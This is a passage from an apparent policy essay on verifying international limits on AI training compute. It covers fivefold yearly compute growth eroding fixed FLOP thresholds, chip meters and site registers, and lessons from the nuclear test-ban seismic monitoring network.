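Epoch AI has estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, if the largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP when work on a network begins and the network takes five years to build, the largest run will by then be 5⁵ = 3,125 times larger, or about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The third column of the table uses a slower rate of about 3.3 times a year, which matches the seven-month doubling of the largest single site's computing capacity.

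| Years after the start | Largest run at 5 times a year (FLOP) | Largest run at 3.3 times a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

At the start, a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP covers a single run. Five years later, on the faster trend, a cluster that needs 100 days for the largest run performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 46 minutes. A company with a thousandth of that computing power needs about a month. A monitoring body that had planned for perhaps a dozen declarations a year would receive hundreds or thousands.

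Something like this has already happened at 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2020, GPT-3 was trained with less compute than that. By Scher and colleagues' figures, dozens of models had passed that level by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), both of which anyone can download.

Raising the threshold would keep the number of declarations small, but as algorithms improve, undeclared training runs below it would produce more capable models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in five years developers could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below even MIRI's proposed ceiling.

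The fivefold rate is an average, and growth has at times been faster or slower. By Belfield's figures, compute rose 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, about tenfold a year. He thinks another 10,000-fold rise by 2030 is possible, or less than fourfold a year. It would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 even took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On the slower trend in the table, the factor after five years is 380 instead of 3,125, and the cluster from the example needs about six hours to pass the threshold, so the slower trend does not justify a fixed threshold either.

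An enforced ceiling such as MIRI's would end the growth, at least among the agreement's members. The growth therefore matters most in the years before an agreement takes effect, while the network is still being built. Scher and colleagues warn that delay also lets chips spread to more owners and gives more countries time to learn to make them.

Meters, registers and inspectors take years to put in place, but none of them has to depend on a particular FLOP threshold, so it makes sense to set them up to work with any threshold. A device that records how much a chip has computed works equally well for a threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁸ FLOP, and officials can change the threshold in a day.

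Growth helps in one way, because new chips soon provide most of the world's computing power. If that power grew 3.3-fold a year and every new chip carried a monitoring device from the end of the third year, older chips would make up only about 9% of the total by the end of the fifth. Those older chips would still have about 35 times as much computing power as the world had at the start. So devices in new chips would make most computing visible fairly quickly, but a monitoring network would still need to find the old chips.

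### Starting before a treaty

The nuclear precedent strongly supports one claim in the AI plans, that technical work can begin long before governments agree on a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts worked through some of the worst years of the Cold War. It had long mandates and chose its own leaders, and national institutes paid for much of the work. Technical results can also change what governments are willing to discuss. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles in the 1980s widened the range of possible agreements and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

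An AI group could copy the two-level scheme of the 1970s. Data centres would routinely send short reports, for example on total chip use, and would keep detailed records to release only on request. The first exercise might involve a few cloud companies and national safety institutes. Some would run harmless jobs of known types, and the others would try to identify the training runs from the reports. A willing group could probably do this within a year, since it needs no treaty or new chips. Later exercises would have to follow quickly. The seismologists let seven years pass between their first and second large tests, and in that time the largest training run would become about 78,000 times larger if it grew fivefold each year.

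The nuclear monitoring network was also useful before it was finished. Console notes that the American national earthquake centre and the International Seismological Centre used the prototype's bulletins to markedly improve their own. When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, the network detected the explosion, although the Vienna organisation had built little more than half of its stations. Giovannini adds that the UN Security Council has recognised that the monitoring contributes to regional stability even though the treaty is not in force.

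Partial coverage is less useful for monitoring AI than for seismic monitoring. A half-built seismic network still covers the whole world, though with less sensitivity, because every station can detect signals from distant countries. A half-built network of data centre meters would miss half the data centres, and a government that wanted to cheat would use those. Partial coverage in AI is therefore most useful for agreements in which nobody has much reason to cheat, such as exchanges of warnings. According to Scher and colleagues, the vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so a body that started with the largest sites would cover most of the computing long before it had covered most of the owners.

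Giovannini suggests separating the nuclear monitoring stations from the treaty and making them an independent observatory, so that they could adopt new technology and survive if the treaty never takes effect. She calls the idea "at best suboptimal" because it might weaken the treaty further. AI has no such treaty, so an observatory could be set up before one.

The history and the designs suggest that some parts of a network could be ready much sooner than others. A register of the largest sites could exist a year or two after the main governments decided to create one, since sales records and satellite images would supply much of the data. Routine notices of large runs could start as soon as national laws required them. Hardware that lets rival states verify what a data centre has computed would take at least the five years that Harack and colleagues allow, and probably longer if the rivals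 have to approve each design. If relations between Washington and Beijing deteriorated as those between Washington and Moscow did after 1998, the hardware could take as long as the stations have.
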